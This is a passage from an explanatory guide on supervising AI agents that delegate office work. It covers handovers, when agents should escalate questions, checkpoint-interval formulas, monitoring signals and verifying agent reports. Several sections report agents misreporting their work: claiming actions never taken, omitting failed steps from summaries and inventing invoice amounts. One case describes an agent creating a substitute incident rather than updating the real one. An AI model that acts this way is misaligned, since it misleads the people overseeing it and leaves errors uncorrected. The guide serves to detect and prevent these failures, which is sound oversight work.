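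Yu and colleagues conclude that a delegating agent must choose the right recipient, hand over at the right point, make sure the preconditions hold, pass on the exact content and identifiers, and repair the handover if the first attempt fails. In the invoice batch, the orchestrator should start the matching only once the table has passed its checks. It should also give the matching subagent the location of the table, the date of the order list and the 2 per cent tolerance.

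This test is demanding because it strictly separates departments. A missing handover could be harmless in a company where the first agent can also access the second system. The agents in the test could also consult only each other, while an office agent can usually reach a person.

### Handovers between doctors

Hospitals have the same problem at every change of shift, when the departing doctor has to brief the next one on each patient. I-PASS, a programme developed for doctors training in paediatrics, gives the handover five parts in a fixed order. The right-hand column applies them to the handover from extraction to matching.

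| Part | In the hospital | In the invoice batch |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable | Which invoices carry the most risk, such as a first payment to a new supplier |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what the plan is | Which invoices are in the table and which are set aside |
| Action list | What to do, when, and who does it | Match these 380 lines by 2 o'clock |
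| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What could go wrong and what to do then | If a corrected invoice arrives, drop the old line and report it |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions | The matching subagent restates the task before it starts |

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after the programme began.

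| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harm to patients | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent, while handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The small change in non-preventable harm was not statistically significant, which makes it less likely that the hospitals just admitted healthier patients or recorded fewer problems of every kind. But the study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during those months could explain part of the drop. Errors also fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The programme included workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign as well as the five-part format, so the effect of the format alone is unknown.

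Later studies support the programme less firmly. Starmer and colleagues (2023) extended it to 32 hospitals and several specialties, where harm related to handovers fell by 47 per cent, but that figure relies on clinicians' own reports. In a randomised trial in intensive care units, Parent and colleagues (2018) found that a version of I-PASS left fewer clinicians feeling unprepared for their shift, but found no change in how long patients stayed or needed a ventilator.

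The fifth part of I-PASS is a form of read-back, in which the receiver restates a message so that the sender can correct it. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) studied read-back for laboratory results given by telephone and found that it revealed an error in 29 of 822 calls.

An agent can misunderstand an instruction but doesn't mishear the numbers in it, so having it repeat the instruction word for word would reveal nothing. One of Yu and colleagues' tasks mentioned two employees and then told the agent to record "the former" as the caller. GPT-5.4 searched the staff directory for a person called Former Former, found nobody and gave up. If the agent had first restated who the caller was, its delegator could have corrected the mistake in seconds.

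An agent may also restate a rule correctly and later break it. The manager will learn more by asking what it would do with particular invoices, such as one with an unreadable total, one 3 per cent above the order and one with a new bank account. A wrong answer shows which line of the brief to rewrite, but a right one is weaker evidence, because the agent may act differently when the same case comes up as invoice 317 of 400.

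### Two ways to get a question wrong

An agent escalates when it stops to put a question or decision to its delegator. It can fail to ask when it should, or ask unnecessarily. Asking is worthwhile under the same condition as checking, c < p × d × L, where c is now the cost of the question and d is the probability that the answer prevents the mistake.

Suppose a question takes four minutes of the manager's time (c), including the time she needs to get back to her own work, and her answer prevents nine mistakes out of ten (d = 0.9). If a mistake would waste L minutes, the agent should ask when the probability of error is above c / (d × L).

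| Possible mistake | Loss | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| Booking an invoice under the wrong expense category | 10 minutes | 44% |
| Paying the wrong supplier | 3 hours | 2.5% |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure should therefore choose the expense category itself but ask about the supplier. A single instruction such as "ask if you are unsure" would make it ask too often about categories or too rarely about suppliers.

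The calculation depends on the agent's estimate of its own error, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident. Suppose the real chance of paying the wrong supplier is 10 per cent, but the agent puts it at 1 per cent. It will calculate that asking saves 1.6 minutes and pay without asking, when asking would have saved 16. The brief above therefore relies mostly on conditions that someone else can verify, such as a difference above 2 per cent, rather than on the agent's confidence.

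Grouping questions saves time. If each question takes four minutes, three to switch between tasks and one to answer, 12 separate questions take 48 minutes and a list of 12 takes 15. The agent can group questions about invoices that can wait, because it can continue with the rest of the batch, but it should ask about a changed bank account immediately, because the change may be a sign of fraud affecting other payments.

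Too many questions also make the answers worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests start approving them without looking closely. Suppose the agent asks its manager about 10 payments that each have a 20 per cent chance of going to the wrong supplier. The answers take 40 minutes and save 324. If the agent also asks about 100 payments that each have a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, and the tired manager prevents only half the mistakes in either group, all 110 answers take 440 minutes and save 270. The extra questions turn a net gain of 284 minutes into a net loss of 170, partly because the manager prevents fewer mistakes among the first 10 payments.

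The response to a failure should depend on how critical and reversible the task is, as well as on the size of the failure. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but a failure in a critical, irreversible task should end the run or go to a person. For long chains of delegation, they also propose fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and request new authority from the human user. Agents in the finance office can't carry liability, so they would have to halt and ask at these points.

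The manager's answer needs limits too. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without using evidence from one class to justify more authority in another. If the manager accepts an invoice 3 per cent above the order because of a delivery charge, she should say whether her answer covers only this invoice, any delivery charge from this supplier or all delivery charges. Otherwise the agent may treat one exception as a general rule.

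### Whether agents ask when they should

Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested this with programming problems from SWE-bench Verified. They removed details from the descriptions and had a language model play a user who knew the full version. Agents solved more of the incomplete problems when they questioned this user, but they often failed to see that they needed to ask because the models were poor at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones.

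These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily. On the most complex tasks in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. These counts can't show whether the questions were necessary, or how often the agent should have asked but didn't. Users may never notice when an agent fails to ask, and those in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated this error both severe and hard to spot.

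Yu and colleagues' recordings contain errors in both directions. One agent had to update an existing incident, INC_051, but searched for it in the wrong field. When it found nothing, it created a new incident and attached the rest of the work to that one. Later agents correctly updated a personnel case, sent an email and arranged a meeting, but the original incident was never updated. Several models made the same kind of substitution.

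Another agent used the wrong name for a calendar, received an error message and moved on to the next step. Its final summary listed the completed work without mentioning the missing meeting. A third agent gave up too easily when the email system rejected its sender address. The system suggested using "me" instead, but the agent abandoned the email and everything that depended on it.

A rule to ask more often would have helped with the missing incident but not with the rejected address, where the agent already had the answer. A brief should therefore also list what the agent should try before asking. For the invoices, the manager could write: "If you can't find a supplier by number, search by name. If that fails too, set the invoice aside. Never create a new supplier." The last sentence forbids the kind of plausible substitute that caused the harm in the INC_051 case.

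### How a question reaches the delegator

A question is useful only if the work can wait for the answer and then continue. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, supports this between agents from different companies. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the version its developers finalised in March 2026, in which every delegated task has an identification number and a state.

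| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The task exists | Work begins |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Any of the states below |
| Input required | The agent needs information | The delegator replies and the task continues |
| Authentication required | The agent needs proof of identity or access | The delegator supplies it and the task continues |
| Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | The task is over | Only a new task |

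If the matching subagent finds two possible orders for an invoice, it sets the task to "input required" and sends its question. The orchestrator replies under the same task number, or passes the question to the manager if the choice is outside its authority. By default, the orchestrator's original request stays open until the task pauses or ends. Ghumare describes three alternatives for long jobs. The orchestrator can ask for the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address where the agent sends them.

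Choosing the wrong state can create extra work. A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, which describes an earlier version of the protocol, explains that a task can't restart once it has ended. If a subagent marks a batch "failed" because one order number is missing, the orchestrator has to create a new task, whereas "input required" would have kept the original one open.

The "submitted" state is also no substitute for read-back. Google Cloud defines it as an acknowledgement that the task has been created, which doesn't show that the agent has understood the task. In the earlier description, two agents can exchange messages about the scope of the work before either creates a task, and that is a good time for the receiver to restate the brief.

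The protocol records that an agent is waiting, but someone still has to answer, and other agents can act in the meantime. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the rejected action remains possible, and recommends connecting the decision to the point where the action takes place. The payment software should therefore block all payments to a supplier, whichever agent requests them, while a question about that supplier's bank account is open.

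### Why people don't call for help

Kennedy and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, observed and interviewed trainee doctors and their teams at three Canadian teaching hospitals. When deciding whether to ask for help, trainees considered how important the clinical question was, whether they could handle it, whether the supervisor was available and approachable, and how asking would affect their reputation. Many believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. To protect it, they saved questions for a good moment, chose carefully whom to ask, and worked out a plan before calling.

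A related obstacle is the authority gradient, an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so wide that it hinders communication. A junior may keep quiet about a senior's mistake, while the senior may overestimate what the junior knows and give too little instruction. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar effects in agents. Models tend to agree with users and follow instructions, so an agent may not challenge a bad request. A capable orchestrator may overestimate a weaker subagent and leave needed details out of its brief.

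They describe a further risk, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions someone carries out without thinking about them. For an agent, this can include almost anything its safety training doesn't forbid. In a chain of agents, each may pass on a slightly mistaken request because nothing in it is prohibited.

| Reason for not asking | Could it apply to an agent? |
|---|---|
| Fear for reputation or career | No. The agent has no career, though training that rewards finished work over questions could have a similar result. |
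| An unapproachable supervisor | Hardly, since an agent has no memory of last month's sharp reply unless someone has stored it. |
| Nobody available | Yes. An unanswered question leaves the work stuck or leads to a guess. |
| Deference to authority | In effect, yes, through the tendency to agree and comply. |
| Failure to see the problem | Yes. The agents that couldn't recognise incomplete instructions are an example. |

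Agents can use two habits that the trainees adopted to protect their credibility. They can save up minor questions, which saves the manager time, and prepare a plan before asking, which makes the question quicker to answer. For example, "Invoice 212 matches orders 88 and 91. I would use 91 because the delivery dates agree. Is that right?" is easier to answer than "Which order?" But the manager can also more easily approve a proposed answer without checking it, so the agent should attach both orders.

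Hospitals have tried to remove individual judgment from the decision to call for help by setting the criteria in advance. A nurse calls an emergency team if, for example, a patient's breathing rate or blood pressure passes a limit, regardless of her own view of the case. In the MERIT trial, Hillman and colleagues (2005) introduced such teams and calling criteria at 12 randomly chosen Australian hospitals and used 11 others as controls. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the control hospitals. Yet the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was similar, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and 5.9 in the controls (p = 0.64).

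One likely reason is that staff often didn't follow the criteria. They called the team to only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Outcomes also improved in the control hospitals during the study, which made a difference harder to detect. The trial is therefore weak evidence against fixed criteria themselves. It is good evidence that publishing a rule doesn't ensure people follow it.

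A delegator can go further with agents than the hospitals could, because software can apply some criteria without waiting for anyone to decide. A program can compare each bank account with the one on file and block the payment if they differ, even if the agent has noticed nothing. This works only for conditions that show up in data the agent didn't write. The rule "Ask if an amount is unreadable" depends on the agent reporting that it couldn't read the amount, so an agent that invents a plausible figure will never trigger it. For poor scans, the manager could have a second program rate each image's quality before extraction starts and send the worst ones straight to a clerk.

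## How often to check

A delegator can write automatic rules only for problems that someone has foreseen, such as a changed bank account. To find other mistakes, someone has to inspect the work at checkpoints, which are planned pauses before the agent continues. Frequent checkpoints take up attention, but if they are rare, the agent can do more work based on an error and then have to redo it.

Suppose the finance manager asks an agent to reconcile the company's account with its largest supplier for the year. The account has 360 entries. For each entry, the agent takes the previous balance, adds an invoice or subtracts a payment, and records the new balance, so one wrong balance makes all the later ones wrong. The supplier's accounts office will confirm the correct balance on any date, but each enquiry takes time. If the agent's balance is found to be wrong, the agent goes back to the last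 confirmed balance and repeats the work from there.

In the batch of 400 separate invoices, by contrast, the manager can correct the bad lines and keep the rest.

### A formula for the interval

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula for the expected cost of a chain of steps like this one:

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

- n is the number of steps in the task.
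- k is the number of steps between checks.
- c is the cost of one check, measured in steps. If an enquiry costs as much as the agent's work on ten entries, c is 10.
- ε is the probability that a step goes wrong.
- T(k) is the expected total cost in steps, including checks and repeated work.

One attempt at a segment of k steps takes k + c units of work. All k steps are correct with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average to pass a segment. There are n/k segments, and the total is the product of the three terms. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that a check never misses one, and that k divides n evenly.

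The table applies it to the supplier account, with c at 10.

| Entries between checks | Total cost if 2% of steps go wrong | Total cost if 0.2% go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,041 | 3,968 |
| 5 | 1,195 | 1,091 |
| 10 | 881 | 735 |
| 18 | 806 | 581 |
| 30 | 880 | 510 |
| 60 | 1,412 | 474 |
| 120 | 4,405 | 496 |
| 360 (only at the end) | about 533,000 | 761 |

Checking after every entry is a lot of work for the manager, who has to make 360 enquiries. Checking only at the end is far worse if the error rate is 2 per cent, because the agent would need an average of about 1,440 attempts at the whole job to get all 360 entries right.

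To find the cheapest interval, Zhao and colleagues define β = −log(1 − ε), using the natural logarithm. For small error rates, β is almost the same as ε. The total cost is lowest where k² + ck = c/β, and solving for k gives

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

When c is 10, the best interval is about 18 steps if ε is 0.02 and about 66 if ε is 0.002. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore needs checking about a quarter as often. If k* isn't a whole number, the best interval is one of the two whole numbers next to it.

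The manager doesn't need a precise estimate of the error rate. If the rate is 2 per cent, checking at any interval from 10 to 30 entries costs at most about 10 per cent more than checking at the best one. But overestimating the agent costs more than underestimating it. If she checks every 60 entries because she believes the error rate is 0.2 per cent, and it is really 2 per cent, the work costs 75 per cent more than it needs to. If she underestimates a very reliable agent and checks every 18 entries, the work costs about 23 per cent more than it needs to.

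When both ε and c × ε are small, k* is close to √(c/ε). This shortcut gives 22 steps instead of 18 in the first case and 71 instead of 66 in the second. It works badly when checks are expensive, and a person's time usually costs far more than an agent's. For example, if an enquiry costs as much as 100 entries and the error rate is 2 per cent, the shortcut gives 71 entries instead of 36, which raises the total cost by about 29 per cent.

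No matter how many resources a check uses, the optimal number of steps between checks (k*) stays below 1/β, roughly the average number of steps between errors. At a 2 per cent error rate, this limit is about 50 steps. Nearly two-thirds of 50-step segments would contain an error, so the agent would spend most of its time repeating work.

The square root comes from an older rule by J. W. Young for saving the state of a long computation in case the machine crashes. Young's interval is √2 times as long as the interval for checking an agent, because a crash is obvious at once and destroys half a segment of work on average. An agent's silent error goes unnoticed until the next check, so the agent has to repeat the whole segment.

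### How well the formula predicted a real model's work

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model. In chains of 16 steps, the model repeatedly multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. In a calibration run, it got 4.9 per cent of steps wrong.

Without added checks, the model got 51 of 100 chains right, compared with a forecast of about 45. On a different set of 100, a program checked the work every four steps and sent the model back to the last correct number when it found an error. Only one of these chains failed. The checked chains took the equivalent of 25.2 steps each on average, as the researchers had forecast, compared with 16 for an unchecked chain.

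When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, required the least total work of the tested intervals, again as forecast. The model needed just over two attempts per chain when its work was checked only at the end.

The chains with and without checks came from different test sets, so the drop from 49 failures to 1 is not an exact measure of the effect of checking. The task was also synthetic. The checking program calculated the correct result for each segment directly by combining the segment's constants, so a delegator who had such a program could do the whole task without an agent. The test therefore supports the formula's arithmetic, but it doesn't show that a delegator could check office work as easily or as reliably.

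Another of their tests is closer to real work, since GPT-6 Astra checked its own answers as it solved chains of 16 maths problems, each of which needed the previous answer. All 70 chains were correct when the model worked one problem at a time, saw only the information it needed and checked each answer. It got 65 of 70 final answers right when it did the whole chain in one go, and 67 when it worked problem by problem with the full history and no checks. These differences are small. The full-history version also gave the model about 11 times as much text to read as the checked version, so checking may not explain all of the difference between those two.

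### Timing checks by people

People who find an error rarely throw away the whole segment. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of eight people supervising commercial agents on five tasks, including copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One also said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

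Most of the time, participants followed the same cycle:

1. Confirm: the user compares the current state of the work with the list of actions the agent has taken.
2. Diagnose: if something is wrong, the user returns to the last confirmed point and inspects each step until they find the first error.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent what went wrong.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

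For example, suppose a user has confirmed the work up to step 4 and next checks it after step 10. If the first error is in step 7, the user inspects steps 5, 6 and 7, and the agent redoes steps 7 to 10. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the agent would also redo steps 5 and 6, even though they are correct.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a recursion, a formula that calculates the cost of one decision from the costs of later ones. Let T(i, j) be the expected time to finish the task if the user has confirmed everything up to step i and next checks after step j. In slightly simplified notation,

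T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) V(j) + Σ F(i, m) [D(i, m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(j) | Time to confirm the work at step j |
| P(i, j) | Probability that all steps after i, up to and including j, are correct |
| F(i, m) | Probability that the first error is in step m |
| D(i, m) | Time to inspect steps i + 1 to m |
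| K(m) | Time to explain the correction |
| R(m, j) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| V(i) | Lowest expected time to finish from step i, over all choices of the next check |

The second term covers the case where the user finds no error and moves on from step j. The sum covers the cases where there is an error, each weighted by its probability. A program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and finds the best next checkpoint for every starting point. The program can leave out K(m), because the user has to explain each correction no matter when they find the error.

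Unlike the checkpoint formula, this method allows each step to have its own error rate and times. In an example with five steps, the agent's chances of success are 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the best schedule had checks after nearly every step when the agent succeeded on 70 per cent of steps or fewer. When it succeeded on 99 per cent, a single check at the end was best. In another simulation, the agent succeeded 75 per cent of the time on steps 6 to 9 and at least 90 per cent of the time on the others, and the schedule had more checks among those four steps.

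Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedule with checkpoints placed at random, in 5,000 simulated runs per setting. Their schedule took slightly less time than the best random setting, which had the same number of checks. When steps are all about equally reliable, as they were in this comparison, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement.

### The study of 48 people

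Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with checks timed by the model and once with a check only at the end.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

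Average completion time fell by 13.54 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end and 2 had no preference. Each check was 38 per cent quicker on average, because participants had to review only the latest steps.

Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. In the late case, the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent had little work to repeat at the end. An early first check is therefore particularly useful, especially if the agent may have misunderstood the instructions.

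The researchers fixed the agents' speed and planted the errors so that only the timing of the checks would differ. Every run contained an error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra checks can only slow those runs down. The average saving in real use would therefore be smaller than 13.54 per cent, even if the agents were otherwise identical. The saving would shrink further with more reliable agents.

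The study also compared the model's schedule with only one alternative, checking at the end. It shows that some checks along the way helped, but a simple rule such as "check every four steps" might have worked just as well with these participants.

People may be poor judges of when to check an agent's work. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, and many considered shopping trivial, although it had the highest error rate per step of the three tasks. A manager who checks an agent less often on "simple" data entry could make the same mistake.

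### When the calculated interval is wrong

Both models assume the agent can go back and redo its work. If the supplier-account agent also paid each invoice as it went, returning to the last correct balance would not bring the money back. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that rollback may be impossible after consequential, irreversible actions. Such actions need approval beforehand, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checks to future work.

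Another assumption is that an agent never repairs its own errors, but the agents in Duan and colleagues' recordings corrected about half of theirs. If the supplier-account agent quickly repaired half of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 2 to 1 per cent and the best interval would grow from 18 to 27 entries.

Errors also cluster. Even in the multiplication test, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply with the number it was working on, so a single average described the data poorly. They show that if the error rate stays between two limits regardless of earlier results, the expected cost stays between the costs at those limits. For the supplier account, with a check every 18 entries and an error rate between 0.2 and 2 per cent, the expected cost is between 581 and 806.

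Those limits must also hold after a failed attempt, and often they won't. If the agent treats a credit note as an invoice, it may make the same mistake each time it repeats the segment. Under the formula, each attempt has a fresh chance of success, but the agent could fail indefinitely. The manager should therefore cap the number of attempts and have a clerk look at the segment after, say, the second failure.

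A check can also miss an error, and the agent then builds on an incorrect balance. One remedy is to combine frequent, light checks with rarer, thorough ones. Zhao and colleagues work through an example with a 5 per cent error rate. The light check takes as much work as 0.2 steps, lets through 1 per cent of wrong steps and rejects 5 per cent of correct ones. The thorough check takes as much work as 2 steps and misses no errors.

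| Checking method | Cost per step of finished work |
|---|---|
| Thorough check about every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks after every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check after every step and a thorough check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

The quick checks catch most errors before the agent builds on them, so a long segment rarely has to be redone after the thorough check. For the supplier account, a program could check that each new balance equals the old one plus or minus the entry, and the manager could make her enquiries less often. The program wouldn't detect a missing or misread entry, but the manager would find the error when she compared the account with the supplier's balance.

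A check often takes longer when there is more work to inspect. Reading 50 invoices takes about ten times as long as reading 5, although confirming one balance takes the same time after 50 entries as after 5. If checking time is proportional to the number of steps inspected, waiting saves no checking time and puts more work at risk, so Zhao and colleagues' formula gives an interval of one step. If a check takes as long as 10 steps of work, plus half a step for each step inspected, the best interval at a 2 per cent error rate is about 15 steps, compared with 18 without the additional time per step.

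The formula also ignores alarm fatigue, because it assumes the hundredth check of the day is as good as the first. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) both warn about overburdened reviewers, but neither gives a number that a manager could put into the formula. A manager who notices that she has stopped reading what she approves would do better to do fewer checks carefully, or to automate the simple ones, than to keep to the calculated interval.

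### Fixed intervals or particular events

A periodic check takes place after a set number of steps, whatever the agent is doing. An event-triggered check takes place when something specific happens, such as an attempt to delete a file.

*Cadence* (2026) shows why a single fixed interval can be a poor choice. In its experiment, a second language model reviewed a programming agent's recent work at regular intervals and gave it advice. The test used 300 problems, of which the agent had solved 145 and failed 155 without this help. The agent solved 23.9 per cent of the problems it had previously failed when its work was reviewed every 3 steps, but only 14.2 per cent when it was reviewed every 15 steps. Among the problems it had already solved, more frequent reviews led to fewer solutions.

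Advice can evidently distract an agent that is doing well. Some of the results may also be due to luck, since an agent might solve a problem on its second attempt without any advice, or fail one that it solved before. A delegator doesn't know at the start of a run which group the run will belong to. They can begin with short intervals between checks and lengthen them if the early checks find nothing wrong.

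Event triggers use information about what the agent is doing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests interrupting an agent based on five considerations:

- whether anyone can undo the action
- whether it affects other people or outside systems
- how confident the agent is that it has understood the request
- how much the action costs
- whether the agent has done it before in this context

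Software can act on most of these without relying on the agent's judgement. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes hooks, small programs that run automatically when an agent uses a tool, writes a file or creates a subagent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders each need an explicit rule, though they don't all need the same oversight.

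An event can also prompt an agent to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured how often programming agents checked their work on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Without reminders, agents running on seven models followed only 7 to 17 per cent of their editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit. It then compared two kinds of reminder.

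| | Periodic reminder | Reminder after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that received one | 66–89% | 80–100% |
| Reminders followed by a check within two turns | 65–81% | 58–72% |

Reminders sent after an edit reached more runs than periodic reminders did, but agents using six of the seven models were somewhat more likely to act on the periodic ones. The periodic reminders came as system messages and the others as user messages, so the format as well as the timing may explain the difference. These figures count checks, including any that missed the error.

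None of these experiments shows that one kind of check is better overall, and each kind has its own weakness. A silent error is unlikely to trigger an event-based check, because nothing unusual seems to happen. A periodic check can find the error, but may come too late to stop an irreversible action. *Agent-Native Applications* therefore combines planned checkpoints with reviews that an agent or orchestrator requests during a run, for example because costs are rising.

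The manager could combine them for the supplier account like this:

| When | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | She approves it | The company may not get the money back |
| After the first 5 entries | A clerk reads them all | A misunderstood instruction will probably show up early |
| After every entry | A program repeats the addition or subtraction | The check costs almost nothing |
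| At a credit note or an entry in a foreign currency | A clerk inspects the entry | Errors are more likely here |
| 18 entries after the last confirmed balance | She asks the supplier for the balance | Nothing else would reveal a missing entry |
| After two failed attempts at a segment | The agent stops and a clerk takes over | The agent may be repeating the same error |

The interval of 18 entries assumes that 2 per cent of entries go wrong and that the other checks catch none of those errors. If the other checks catch most of the errors, the manager can enquire less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends relaxing approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates its reliability. The manager could keep the interval at 18 for the first few accounts, count how many balances the supplier rejects, and use that count to recalculate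 ε.

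## Watching the work and verifying the agent's reports

At a checkpoint, the finance manager can read the agent's summary, look through the table of invoices, or compare the table with the original invoices. Only the comparison would expose an amount the agent had made up, so a delegator has to choose what to check as well as when.

### What to observe

Tomašev and colleagues divide monitoring into five choices, each with a lighter and a more intensive option. They recommend combining several kinds.

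| Choice | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| What to follow | The finished result | The steps, resources and methods as well |
| Where to see progress | Traces in shared files and databases | Status reports from the agent |
| How far to look inside | Inputs and outputs only | Reasoning, decision rules and memory |
| How to treat private data | The agent reveals its data and unfinished work | The agent proves that its work is correct without revealing the data |
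| How far down a chain to look | The agent that received the task | Its subagents too, through signed reports |

A delegator can check a result once, after the work ends. Following the process takes more effort, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters. Suppose the payment subagent drafts a payment to the right bank account. The draft doesn't show whether the subagent took the account number from the company's supplier file or copied it from the invoice. Both methods give the right payment this month, but a subagent that copies account numbers from invoices will send money to a forger's account when it receives a forged invoice.

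To follow progress, the manager can ask for status reports or watch the traces the agent leaves in shared files. Tomašev and colleagues describe traces as less intrusive but possibly less precise. If a table stops growing, for example, the agent could be stuck, waiting for an answer or finished. For verification, though, traces are often better evidence than status reports, because the payment software records a draft whether or not the agent mentions it.

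Some agents also let the delegator read their reasoning, while an agent from another company may show only inputs and outputs. Reading the reasoning can help the delegator find the cause of a mistake, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that what a model writes doesn't always match what happens inside it. A line such as "total unreadable, use last month's" is a good reason to open that invoice, but the lack of one isn't a reason to skip it. The agent that invented bill amounts in Wang and colleagues' study didn't mention the problem in its reasoning either.

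The privacy choice matters when an agent works on data that the delegator is not allowed to see. The agent can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the figures. A finance manager whose agent works on her own company's invoices does not need this. A proof that the agent added the amounts correctly also would not show that it had read them correctly.

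### Signals for the invoice batch

The manager can get most of her evidence from records that the company already keeps.

| Signal | Source | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of invoices, compared with lines in the table plus exceptions | Folder listing | Skipped or duplicated invoices |
| Amounts on a random sample of invoices | Original images, read by a clerk | Misread or invented amounts |
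| Which invoice files the subagent opened | Log of the storage system | A line for an invoice that the subagent never read |
| Changes to supplier records | Change history of the accounting system | A new supplier or an altered bank account |
| Drafted, cancelled and released payments | Payment software | A "cancelled" payment that is still waiting, or a release without approval |
| Actions that returned an error | Log of the software that runs the agent | A failed step missing from the final report |
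| Running time and cost per invoice | Usage records | An agent that is stuck or repeating itself |
| Money that left the account | Bank statement | A payment to the wrong account, or two payments for one invoice |
| Reminders from suppliers | Incoming post | An invoice that the agent reported as drafted but left out |

No single signal detects every failure. The storage log shows that the subagent opened a file, but not that it read the amount correctly. The bank statement is excellent evidence of where the money went, but it arrives too late for the company to cancel a payment. To prevent a loss, the manager needs to check the signals in the upper rows before she approves the release. She can later use the bank statement to find out whether those checks missed anything.

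### Why a report needs separate evidence

Agents can hand in work that is wrong or unfinished. In the 1,750 recorded runs that Jarmak reports, four models worked on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its trials, but only 44 per cent of them passed an external check, so a delegator who only counted submissions would have missed the failures. Some agents also report actions they never took. About a tenth of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues counted on Reddit were about this.

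Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that verification must compare the observed state of the world with the objective and the limits that the delegator set. Asking the same model whether it thinks it succeeded doesn't count. By their standard, the evidence should also cover important side effects. All 400 invoices could be in order even if the agent had changed a bank account that nobody asked it to touch, so the manager should compare the supplier file before and after the run.

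Suppose the agent reports that it has drafted 380 payments, set 15 invoices aside and failed to open 5. The manager can check this in a few minutes:

1. She counts the drafts in the payment software.
2. She opens the list of exceptions and looks for the 15 invoices and the reasons.
3. She tries to open the 5 files herself.
4. She picks some drafts at random and compares each with the original invoice and the supplier file.

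The first three steps test whether the report is true. Only the fourth tests whether the drafts are right.

Evidence is weaker if it comes from the agent's own work. When the drafts and the table have the same total, the manager learns that the payment subagent copied the amounts faithfully, but any misread amount is in both totals. The same problem arises when a programming agent writes both the code and its tests, because a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both. A log is also poor evidence if the agent can edit it.

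A sound record can still mislead if the check is faulty. Jarmak distinguishes between whether a verifier ran properly on the intended version of the work and whether it can tell good work from bad. A check of the table at two o'clock does not cover a line that the agent changed at three. A program that tests whether every amount is a positive number may run perfectly and still accept invented amounts.

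### Supervision that the trainee doesn't see

Clinical supervisors also rely on evidence other than what a trainee tells them. *Clinical Oversight* (Kennedy, Lingard and Baker, 2007) identifies three kinds of oversight and a point at which the supervisor takes over the patient's care.

| Activity | In the hospital | In the invoice batch |
|---|---|---|
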